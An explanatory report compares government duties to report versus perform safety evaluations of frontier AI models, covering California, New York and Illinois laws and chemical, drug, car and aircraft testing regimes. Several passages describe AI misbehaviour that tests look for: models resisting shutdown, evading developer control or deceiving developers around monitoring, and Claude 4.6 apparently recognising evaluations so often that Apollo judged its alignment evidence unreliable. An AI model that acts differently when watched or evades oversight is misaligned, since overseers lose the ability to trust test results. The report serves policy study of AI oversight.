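# Can governments require safety evaluations of frontier AI models? Reporting duties and mandated tests compared

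## What is the difference between a duty to report safety tests and a duty to perform them?

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do, run to learn whether it could cause serious harm. Developers began running these tests voluntarily, and lawmakers have since begun to legislate on them. Some laws require developers to disclose the tests they have run, while others require them to run tests, sometimes to a set standard and sometimes before the model's public release. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment survey in which roughly three out of four Californians wanted government to require testing of advanced models. California's own law on such models, SB 53, mostly concerns disclosure.

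### Frontier models

These laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) loosely defined a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average ability of the best existing models, and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They admitted that working out an "average" ability would take many judgement calls.

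A company needs to know before it starts training whether a law will cover the result, so legislators usually use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union's strictest rules start at a tenth of that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds.

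### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation starts with tasks that stand in for the harm, because testing the harm directly would be dangerous. To assess whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, for example, testers ask it questions about laboratory methods or give it flawed protocols to correct. An uplift study is more demanding and compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

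The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task when asked once in plain words but succeed when testers give it software tools, more computing time, extra training or a better-worded request. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance with EU law, treats this step as essential. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

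The test is then scored using criteria that define success and the number of attempts allowed. Finally, the developer compares the score with a danger threshold, the score at which it has said it will treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards or hold back release.

A safety test's score means little without details of how the test was run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a synthesis of views from an international meeting of scientists, recommends that evaluation reports document the version tested, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to real risk. It also warns that a model could behave worse than testers observed, and that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. A reassuring score can therefore come from a weak test as well as from a safe model, so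 it matters whether a law covers the quality of a test or only its result.

### Capability and alignment

Shevlane and colleagues divided evaluations for extreme risks into two types. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as find and exploit flaws in software or give workable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to act as its developer intends. Testers might check whether it resists being shut down, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or readily gives in when a malicious user pushes it to help.

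Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Such a model would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it behaves as intended.

That evidence is hard to get because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The Singapore document reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned being under evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

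### Five kinds of legal duty

Laws about evaluations fall into five kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest by how much of the decision each takes away from the developer.

- A reporting duty obliges a developer to disclose information, such as test results, to a regulator or the public.
- A self-set duty obliges a developer to publish its own safety framework and then follow it. A safety framework is a document stating which risks the developer tests for, what results count as dangerous and what it will then do. SB 53 combines this duty with reporting duties, and has been in force since 1 January 2026.
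- A general duty to evaluate obliges a developer to assess a model's risks but leaves the method to the developer. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, is close to this kind, though its call for protocols "reflecting the state of the art" leans towards the next one.
- A mandated evaluation standard fixes which evaluation the developer must run, how well, or by whom.
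- A release condition makes a model's release depend on an evaluation, its result or an official approval. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes, would bar developers from releasing covered models unless they took part in a government testing programme.

One statute can contain several of these, and often does.

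Any of the five duties could assign testing to the developer, an independent evaluator or a government body. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal testing, because a developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. The drawback is that the company evaluates its own model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. At the lowest level of access it describes, evaluators can do little more than put questions to the model and read the answers, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings. Money is another difficulty. The Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products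 they test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements. According to CSIS, these agreements provide for testing models from five leading developers before release.

### One weak test under five laws

A hypothetical company, Alder, has a new model ready for release and wants to know whether it would help novices make a pathogen. Its staff ask the customer version of the model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology, once each and without tools. That version refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and Alder counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The model scores 31%, which is below Alder's danger threshold of 50%, so Alder records the risk as low.

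The test is weak because the model could still refuse requests, so the results reflected its refusals as much as its ability. Determined users get around refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. A better test would use a version of the model without refusals, give it tools, and add an uplift study with real novices.

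| Duty | What Alder must do | What counts as a breach | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Disclose the test and its result | Withholding, delaying or misdescribing the result | The score, and the test's weakness only if the law asks about method |
| Self-set duty | Publish a safety framework and do what it promises | Skipping a test that the framework promises | What Alder promised, for comparison with what it did |
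| General duty to evaluate | Assess the pathogen risk by a method of its own choice | Making no assessment, or one too poor to deserve the name | That an assessment exists, and its quality if the regulator can see the records |
| Mandated evaluation standard | Run the prescribed test in the prescribed way | Relying on the 200 questions | A result it can compare with other companies' results |
| Release condition | Keep the model back until it meets the condition | Releasing early | The evidence, before the public has the model |

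A truthful report of the 31% satisfies the reporting duty. Alder risks liability only if it overstates the finding, such as by announcing that the model cannot help a novice. SB 53, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Under a self-set duty, the outcome depends on how the company worded its framework. If Alder's framework promises an uplift study, releasing the model based on the questions alone is a breach. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the release probably isn't a breach. Under a general duty to evaluate, the dispute would be over whether the questions count as an assessment of the risk at all. The regulator would point to the refusals, and Alder would answer that the law lets it choose the method.

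A mandated evaluation standard settles that dispute in advance, but it writes a particular test into law, and developers regularly outgrow or game current tests. A release condition is the strongest of the five, yet it does little if the rule requires only that some evaluation come before release, because Alder's 200 questions would satisfy it. The condition constrains developers when the rule also sets a standard for the test or requires an official to approve the result.

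### Where the line blurs

Depending on its wording, a duty to report safety tests can require almost nothing or amount to a duty to perform them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked, did both in a single clause. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, was to write guidance on red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until NIST had done so, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons and some other dangers. This wording gives developers a reason not to test, because a company that ran a weak test would have to disclose it, while a rival that ran none would have nothing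 to report.

Once the guidance existed, companies were to report how their models performed in relevant testing based on it. A company would find it difficult to report a model's performance in a named test without running the test, so in practice this reporting duty worked as a mandated evaluation standard. A company's lawyers might still have argued that "results" meant only results the company already had. To close that gap, a drafter can require a report for every model, including a plain statement when no test took place. This still doesn't compel testing, but the regulator learns where testing is missing.

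SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. On its own, that wording imposes no duty on a company that has made no assessment. But the law also requires the company to publish a framework describing how it assesses that risk, and to comply with it, so a company that promises quarterly assessments in its framework must perform them.

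This makes a developer's published promises enforceable. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the Act's civil penalties at up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still writes its own framework. It can make vague promises, which are hard to break, and it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

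Timing can also make the distinction less clear. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, so releasing the model without the report breaks the law. This requirement resembles a release condition, but nothing in the report, however alarming, makes the release unlawful under that provision.

### Can governments require evaluations? A short answer

Governments can require safety evaluations of frontier AI models, and the European Union already does. Its legislature imposed a duty to evaluate that has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission is responsible for enforcing it. The Commission's enforcement powers start a year after the duty, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

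In the United States, Congress and state legislatures can pass laws within constitutional limits, but a president has to work from statutes that Congress has already passed. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence, to demand reports. Whether that Act would also support an order to run tests is a separate legal question.

Governments have rarely required safety tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU's rules connect assessment to enforceable follow-through. Among American states, California requires only reporting and compliance with duties that developers set themselves, while Illinois's SB 315, approved by June 2026, requires outside evaluation. The federal government has so far only invited developers, through a presidential order of June 2026, to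 give it up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* notes that the order explicitly makes no testing mandatory. Several competing bills would require testing, including one from Anthropic, an AI developer, that was still a private draft in early November 2026. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the draft would also let a federal judge halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

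## How do governments already make other industries test their products?

Laws commonly require product testing. In the United States, drug makers have had to supply evidence of safety since 1938, and carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards since the late 1960s. The most useful comparison for AI is the US law on industrial chemicals. It gives the regulator separate powers to collect information and to order tests, but for forty years the regulator could seldom order tests.

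### Three powers over chemicals

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of it. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the Act divides EPA's powers among its sections.

Section 8, which covers reporting, lets EPA require companies to keep records and to submit production figures, uses and copies of health and safety studies. Companies must also report any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk, but they don't have to carry out studies to find such information. GAO also noted that a company whose tests found a chemical harmless generally had no standing duty to send EPA the results.

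Under Section 5, a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical and must attach any test data it has. The Act does not specify tests that the company must run first. EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to volunteer them. EPA instead predicted toxicity by comparing each new chemical with others of similar structure. The accuracy of these predictions varied. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, predictions of the effects of certain polymers were highly accurate for trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth.

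Section 4 lets EPA order tests. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, each rule or order must name the chemical, the test protocols and, for existing chemicals, a deadline. The companies that make or process the chemical run the tests and pay for them, though EPA may let them appoint one company or a qualified third party to do the work for all of them. A company that EPA excuses because a competitor has already produced the data must reimburse the competitor for part of the cost. In *Shell Chemical Co v. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA had estimated that testing a single chemical would cost between $1.9 million and $2.8 million.

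Section 8 imposes a reporting duty, while an order under section 4 sets a mandated evaluation standard for one product. Because Congress wrote the two powers separately and attached different conditions to them, companies can argue that a statute that refers only to information does not give a regulator the power to order tests.

### Why EPA ordered so few tests

Under the original section 4, EPA had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities, with substantial human exposure or release into the environment.

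The risk finding was close to circular because EPA needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide it. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' report on the bill that became the 2016 reform, *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2015), recorded the concern that the finding was "often difficult to make in the absence of the information that testing would provide". The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2015) called this requirement a Catch-22.

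The courts made the required finding easier for EPA to make than those descriptions suggest. In 1986 EPA ordered tests on 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid used in making metal soaps. Manufacturers argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. Chief Judge Wald (1988), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected that argument and held that a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspicion was enough. EPA could rely on animal studies of the acid and similar chemicals. It could also infer skin contact, since about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of the acid a year and no federal rule required them to wear gloves. Two years later Judge Garwood, of another federal appeals court, noted that EPA did not have to find a risk if it relied on quantity and exposure.

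So EPA needed grounds for suspicion, which it might find if a chemical resembled known ones or if people were known to be exposed to it. This was harder when EPA knew nothing about the chemical. Its officials told GAO that exposure was particularly hard to establish because they needed to know how many people came into contact with a chemical, by what route, in what amount and for how long. Industry representatives suggested that EPA use section 8 to collect existing data and then section 4 to require any tests still needed. EPA replied that making two sets of rules, one after the other, was slow, costly and inefficient.

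The procedure probably hindered testing as much as the finding did. EPA could require tests only by making a formal rule, which needed a published proposal, public comments and a record that would survive a court challenge. Officials said this took two to ten years.

By 2005 EPA had issued test rules for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory, or about one in 440. A decade later, the Senate committee counted about 200 chemicals in almost forty years. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals fourteen years after the Act passed. These figures somewhat understate what EPA achieved, because the inventory includes chemicals that nobody makes any more, and by 2005 companies had also negotiated agreements, which EPA considered enforceable, to test about 60 chemicals.

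EPA got more data by asking companies for it than by requiring it. In 1998 it started a voluntary programme for about 2,800 chemicals produced in large amounts, far more than it had ever covered by rule. But companies could meet their commitments with existing data, computer predictions or new tests, and they declined to sponsor about 300 of the chemicals. EPA had tried voluntary testing before, but in 1984 a federal judge held that it could not negotiate informal testing agreements in place of the rulemaking the Act prescribed.

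EPA had more leverage over new chemicals. It could restrict a new chemical until it had enough data to judge the risk, although Section 5 gave it no power to order tests. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted. In over 1,600 of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after learning that EPA planned to require testing or restrict the chemical. A power to delay sales can thus partly substitute for a power to order tests.

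### What changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments kept the old power and added another. EPA may now require new information when it decides the information is necessary to review a new chemical or to carry out a risk evaluation of an existing one. It does not first have to find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that quantities and exposure are substantial. It can also issue an order directly to the companies instead of making a rule. EPA must explain in writing why it needs the information and how it used what was already available, and it must normally begin with simple screening tests.

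The amendments removed the circularity but did not produce a large number of tests. EPA's *Overview on Activities Involved in Issuing a TSCA Section 4 Order* (2022) describes issuing an order as a "complex and months-long process", though quicker than a rulemaking, which takes years. EPA's undated *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* has 15 entries, and the earliest order dates from March 2020. Five of the chemicals are PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated compounds. Lawyers writing in National Law Review said the agency was expected to start ten PFAS orders a year.

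Judges also still check EPA's reasons closely. In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, partly by feeding it to bobwhite quail to see whether they reproduced normally. The companies' trade association challenged the quail test. Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, set the order aside because EPA had relied partly on material it had not made public before the lawsuit. She left EPA's power to order tests intact and sent the matter back for better evidence.

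Reporting duties can also be delayed. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's 2026 *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, EPA has postponed the start of reporting under its section 8 PFAS rule to 31 January 2027 at the latest.

### Drugs, cars and aircraft

| Product | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (US) | EPA, in each rule or order | The makers, or a laboratory they appoint | The makers | Possible restrictions, after a separate decision by EPA |
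| Drugs (US) | The maker designs trials under federal rules | The maker, usually through hospitals and contractors | The maker | No approval, so no lawful sale |
| Cars (US safety rules) | The federal road safety agency | The maker checks its own cars, and the agency tests some after they go on sale | The maker, and the agency for its own tests | Recall, free repair and possible fines |
| Cars (EU) | EU and United Nations rules | A designated testing body, or the maker with that body watching | The maker | No approval, so no sale of that type |
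| Aircraft (US) | The aviation regulator sets standards, and the maker proposes how to show compliance | The maker, with some staff acting for the regulator | The maker | No certificate until the maker fixes the fault |

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed about a hundred people. The firm had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Since 1962 they have also had to prove through clinical trials that the drug works, and to wait for the Food and Drug Administration's approval. The agency can demand a trial without first suspecting that a drug is dangerous, so it doesn't face the problem that held EPA back.

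In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet government safety standards and do not need approval before sale. The standards include detailed test procedures. A manufacturer may rely on simulations or other evidence instead of running these tests if it takes reasonable care, but the car must pass if the regulator buys one and tests it. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, and the approval is valid across the Union.

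Approval before sale does not prevent cheating. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. AI models can also recognise tests, even without being programmed to do so.

Aircraft makers need a certificate for each design, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the checking to the makers' own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 described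 a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the agency.

Not everyone blamed delegation itself. An advisory committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December, giving the FAA more say over which company employees could act on its behalf. The inquiries suggest a regulator can let a company do the testing only if the regulator's own staff understand the product well enough to question the results.

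### How well does the analogy hold?

Supporters of mandatory AI evaluations can point to these laws as proof that the idea is not new and can work. Critics can answer that frontier models have many purposes, change after release and lack established tests.

The first difference weakens the comparison with drugs the most. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses and weigh its benefits against its risks for those uses, but a frontier model has no list of stated uses. Chemicals are closer, because a single compound can go into paint, plastics and cleaning products. A toxicity test measures how harmful the compound is, whatever its use, and an AI law could require tests for particular dangers, such as help with making a pathogen. Tracking actual use is harder. GAO found that a company could increase production of a new chemical or find other uses for it without telling EPA, unless EPA had made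 a special rule. EPA had required notice of new uses for only about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed.

Aviation offers a closer parallel for changes after release. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of a design from the 1960s, so its review focused on what had changed. But Boeing made the flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. The same problem would arise under an AI law when a developer retrains a released model or connects it to new tools. The law would have to specify which changes require a new evaluation, and someone would have to check the developer's description of each change.

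The lack of settled tests is the most serious of the three objections. In its test orders, EPA cites numbered protocols that laboratories already know how to run. Evaluations of frontier models are newer and less reliable, and developers don't yet have a comparable set of protocols to choose from.

One reply is that several of these regimes also began before their tests were mature. Drug law is a good example. The 1938 Act called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", ten years before British researchers published what historians usually call the first modern randomised trial of a medicine. Detailed federal rules on what makes a trial adequate followed only in 1970. Chemical regulation is a weaker example. The international test guidelines that EPA's orders now cite first appeared in 1981, five years after the Toxic Substances Control Act. Aviation regulators also started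 early, but they learned partly from disasters. Engineers understood metal fatigue in pressurised cabins much better after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, and regulators then changed the rules.

Congress told the car safety regulator to base its first standards on existing ones, so the government began with tests that were already in use. When the regulator later required a less settled test, for airbags and other automatic restraints, a federal appeals court rejected part of the rule in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The statute required objective tests, but the rule described the crash-test dummy so loosely that results could differ from one dummy to another. The regulator had to specify a better dummy before it could enforce the test.

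The reply therefore works better for some duties than for others. Drug makers had an open-ended duty to test adequately, which regulators could make more demanding as methods improved. That is a precedent for a general duty to evaluate AI models, with a regulator that can reject poor work. The Chrysler case shows the risk of writing a particular evaluation into law before different laboratories can get the same result from it.

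An AI law that let a regulator order an evaluation only after finding evidence that the particular model might be dangerous would repeat the mistake of the 1976 chemicals statute. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer knows how much computation it used and the regulator needs no evidence of harm. Section 4 of the chemicals statute also requires EPA to review its prescribed test protocols at least once every 12 months and revise them where necessary. An AI law could borrow that provision to keep its tests current, though developers may release several new models between reviews.

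## What must a developer do under the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

Three American states have enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties don't apply until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a core template that all three share. The laws rely on reporting duties and duties that developers set for themselves. None names a test that a developer must run or lets an official block a release because of a test result.

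### Who the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

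Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little could train a model above the compute threshold without having to produce a safety framework or an account of its tests. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

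Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
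- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does harm that builds up over many separate incidents.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes. The law's main requirement is that a large developer write, publish, implement and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and its review of both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They also include outside assessment, the security of unreleased models, incident response and the risks of the company's own use of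 its models.

The word "approaches" lets the developer decide nearly all of the framework's content. For instance, a framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but a statement that it uses none would arguably be enough. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

The Act also requires every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Developers may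 redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Using a model only inside the company does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a report. Instead, large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

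Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that it materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so a developer whose tests reveal such behaviour has no incident to report, though the result may appear in a later summary.

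Under the text that AGORA reproduces, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to let them report anonymously within the company.

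### Does SB 53 ever require a particular test?

SB 53 does not prescribe a test, a pass mark or a method. It is less clear whether a large developer must run some test of its own choosing, but the better reading is that it must assess its models somehow. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a document that provided for no assessment would hardly fit that definition. A court would have to infer this limited, general duty to evaluate from the definition, and a company's lawyers could argue instead that the Act requires only a description of how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds".

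A developer must run a particular test only if it has promised to in its framework, and only while that promise remains in effect. A competitor that promised less testing could legally do less.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about whether it goes far enough. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it wants companies to have reasonable safeguards and hold back models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards.

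*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. SB 53 specifies the companies' part in much more detail than the state's. It gives officials no express power to inspect a model, see the underlying test records or order a new test, so verification depends heavily on what developers put in their summaries and what employees report.

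### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed a considerably stricter law in June 2025 and then replaced it. The original law covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The law also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a larger one. The cut-off for those models was $5 million in computing costs, according to National Law Review.

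The text from the New York State Senate required a covered company to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail how it would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The protocol had to explain how the tests assessed whether the model could evade control and whether someone could misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. The company chose its own method, but the law came close to imposing a general duty to evaluate because it listed what the tests had to cover.

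Two other provisions strengthened the testing requirement. Companies had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. They also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This came close to a release condition, although no official had to approve a model in advance. The company would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have challenged its judgement in court.

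Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later as a "chapter amendment", a common arrangement in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates her signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The stricter original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so it may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

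The amendment repealed the June text outright. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains, much of the replacement came from California's law. It removed:

- the required description of the testing procedure and the list of questions the tests had to answer
- the duty to keep records that would let others repeat the tests
- the duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks
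- the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- the coverage of distilled models below the main threshold.

The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Some changes made the law stricter for developers. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the new version dropped wording that would have required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

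New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in some respects. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, which gives the attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They need the agreement of a new office within the Department of Financial Services to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. But the law contains no protection for whistleblowers.

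The new office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which might include fuller accounts of test methods. Its express power to add requirements concerns information, much like section 8 of the chemicals statute. The Act has no equivalent to section 4 of that statute, which separately empowers EPA to order tests, so a rule that compelled a particular evaluation would be open to challenge.

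No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. This filing requirement is not a release condition, because the statement contains nothing about safety and the law does not make operation depend on any official's approval. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

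### What the Illinois audit examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats California's ten framework subjects almost word for word and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and penalty levels. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement each year from 1 January 2027. Its chief addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

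For a year, Illinois may require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. The framework duty starts in 2028, but the subsection on release reports, which requires the summaries, has no date of its own. It therefore seems to apply from 1 January 2027, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives as the Act's general starting date.

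The Illinois Act requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to test the model. The Act's wording therefore does not support Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which classifies the law as a testing requirement, or CSIS, which discusses it as a case of mandatory third-party model evaluation.

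Even so, the audit could reveal a good deal about testing. A developer must comply with its own framework, so an auditor has to check whether it ran the tests it promised. The same section forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might also check whether the test results supported what the company told the public. A separate clause, which lets developers comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, describes the equivalent audits as covering a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Legislators may therefore have expected the audit to go beyond paperwork, but the clause is weak evidence against the plain words of the main provision.

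The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. (California legislators have considered enrolling AI auditors in a separate bill, AB 1405.)

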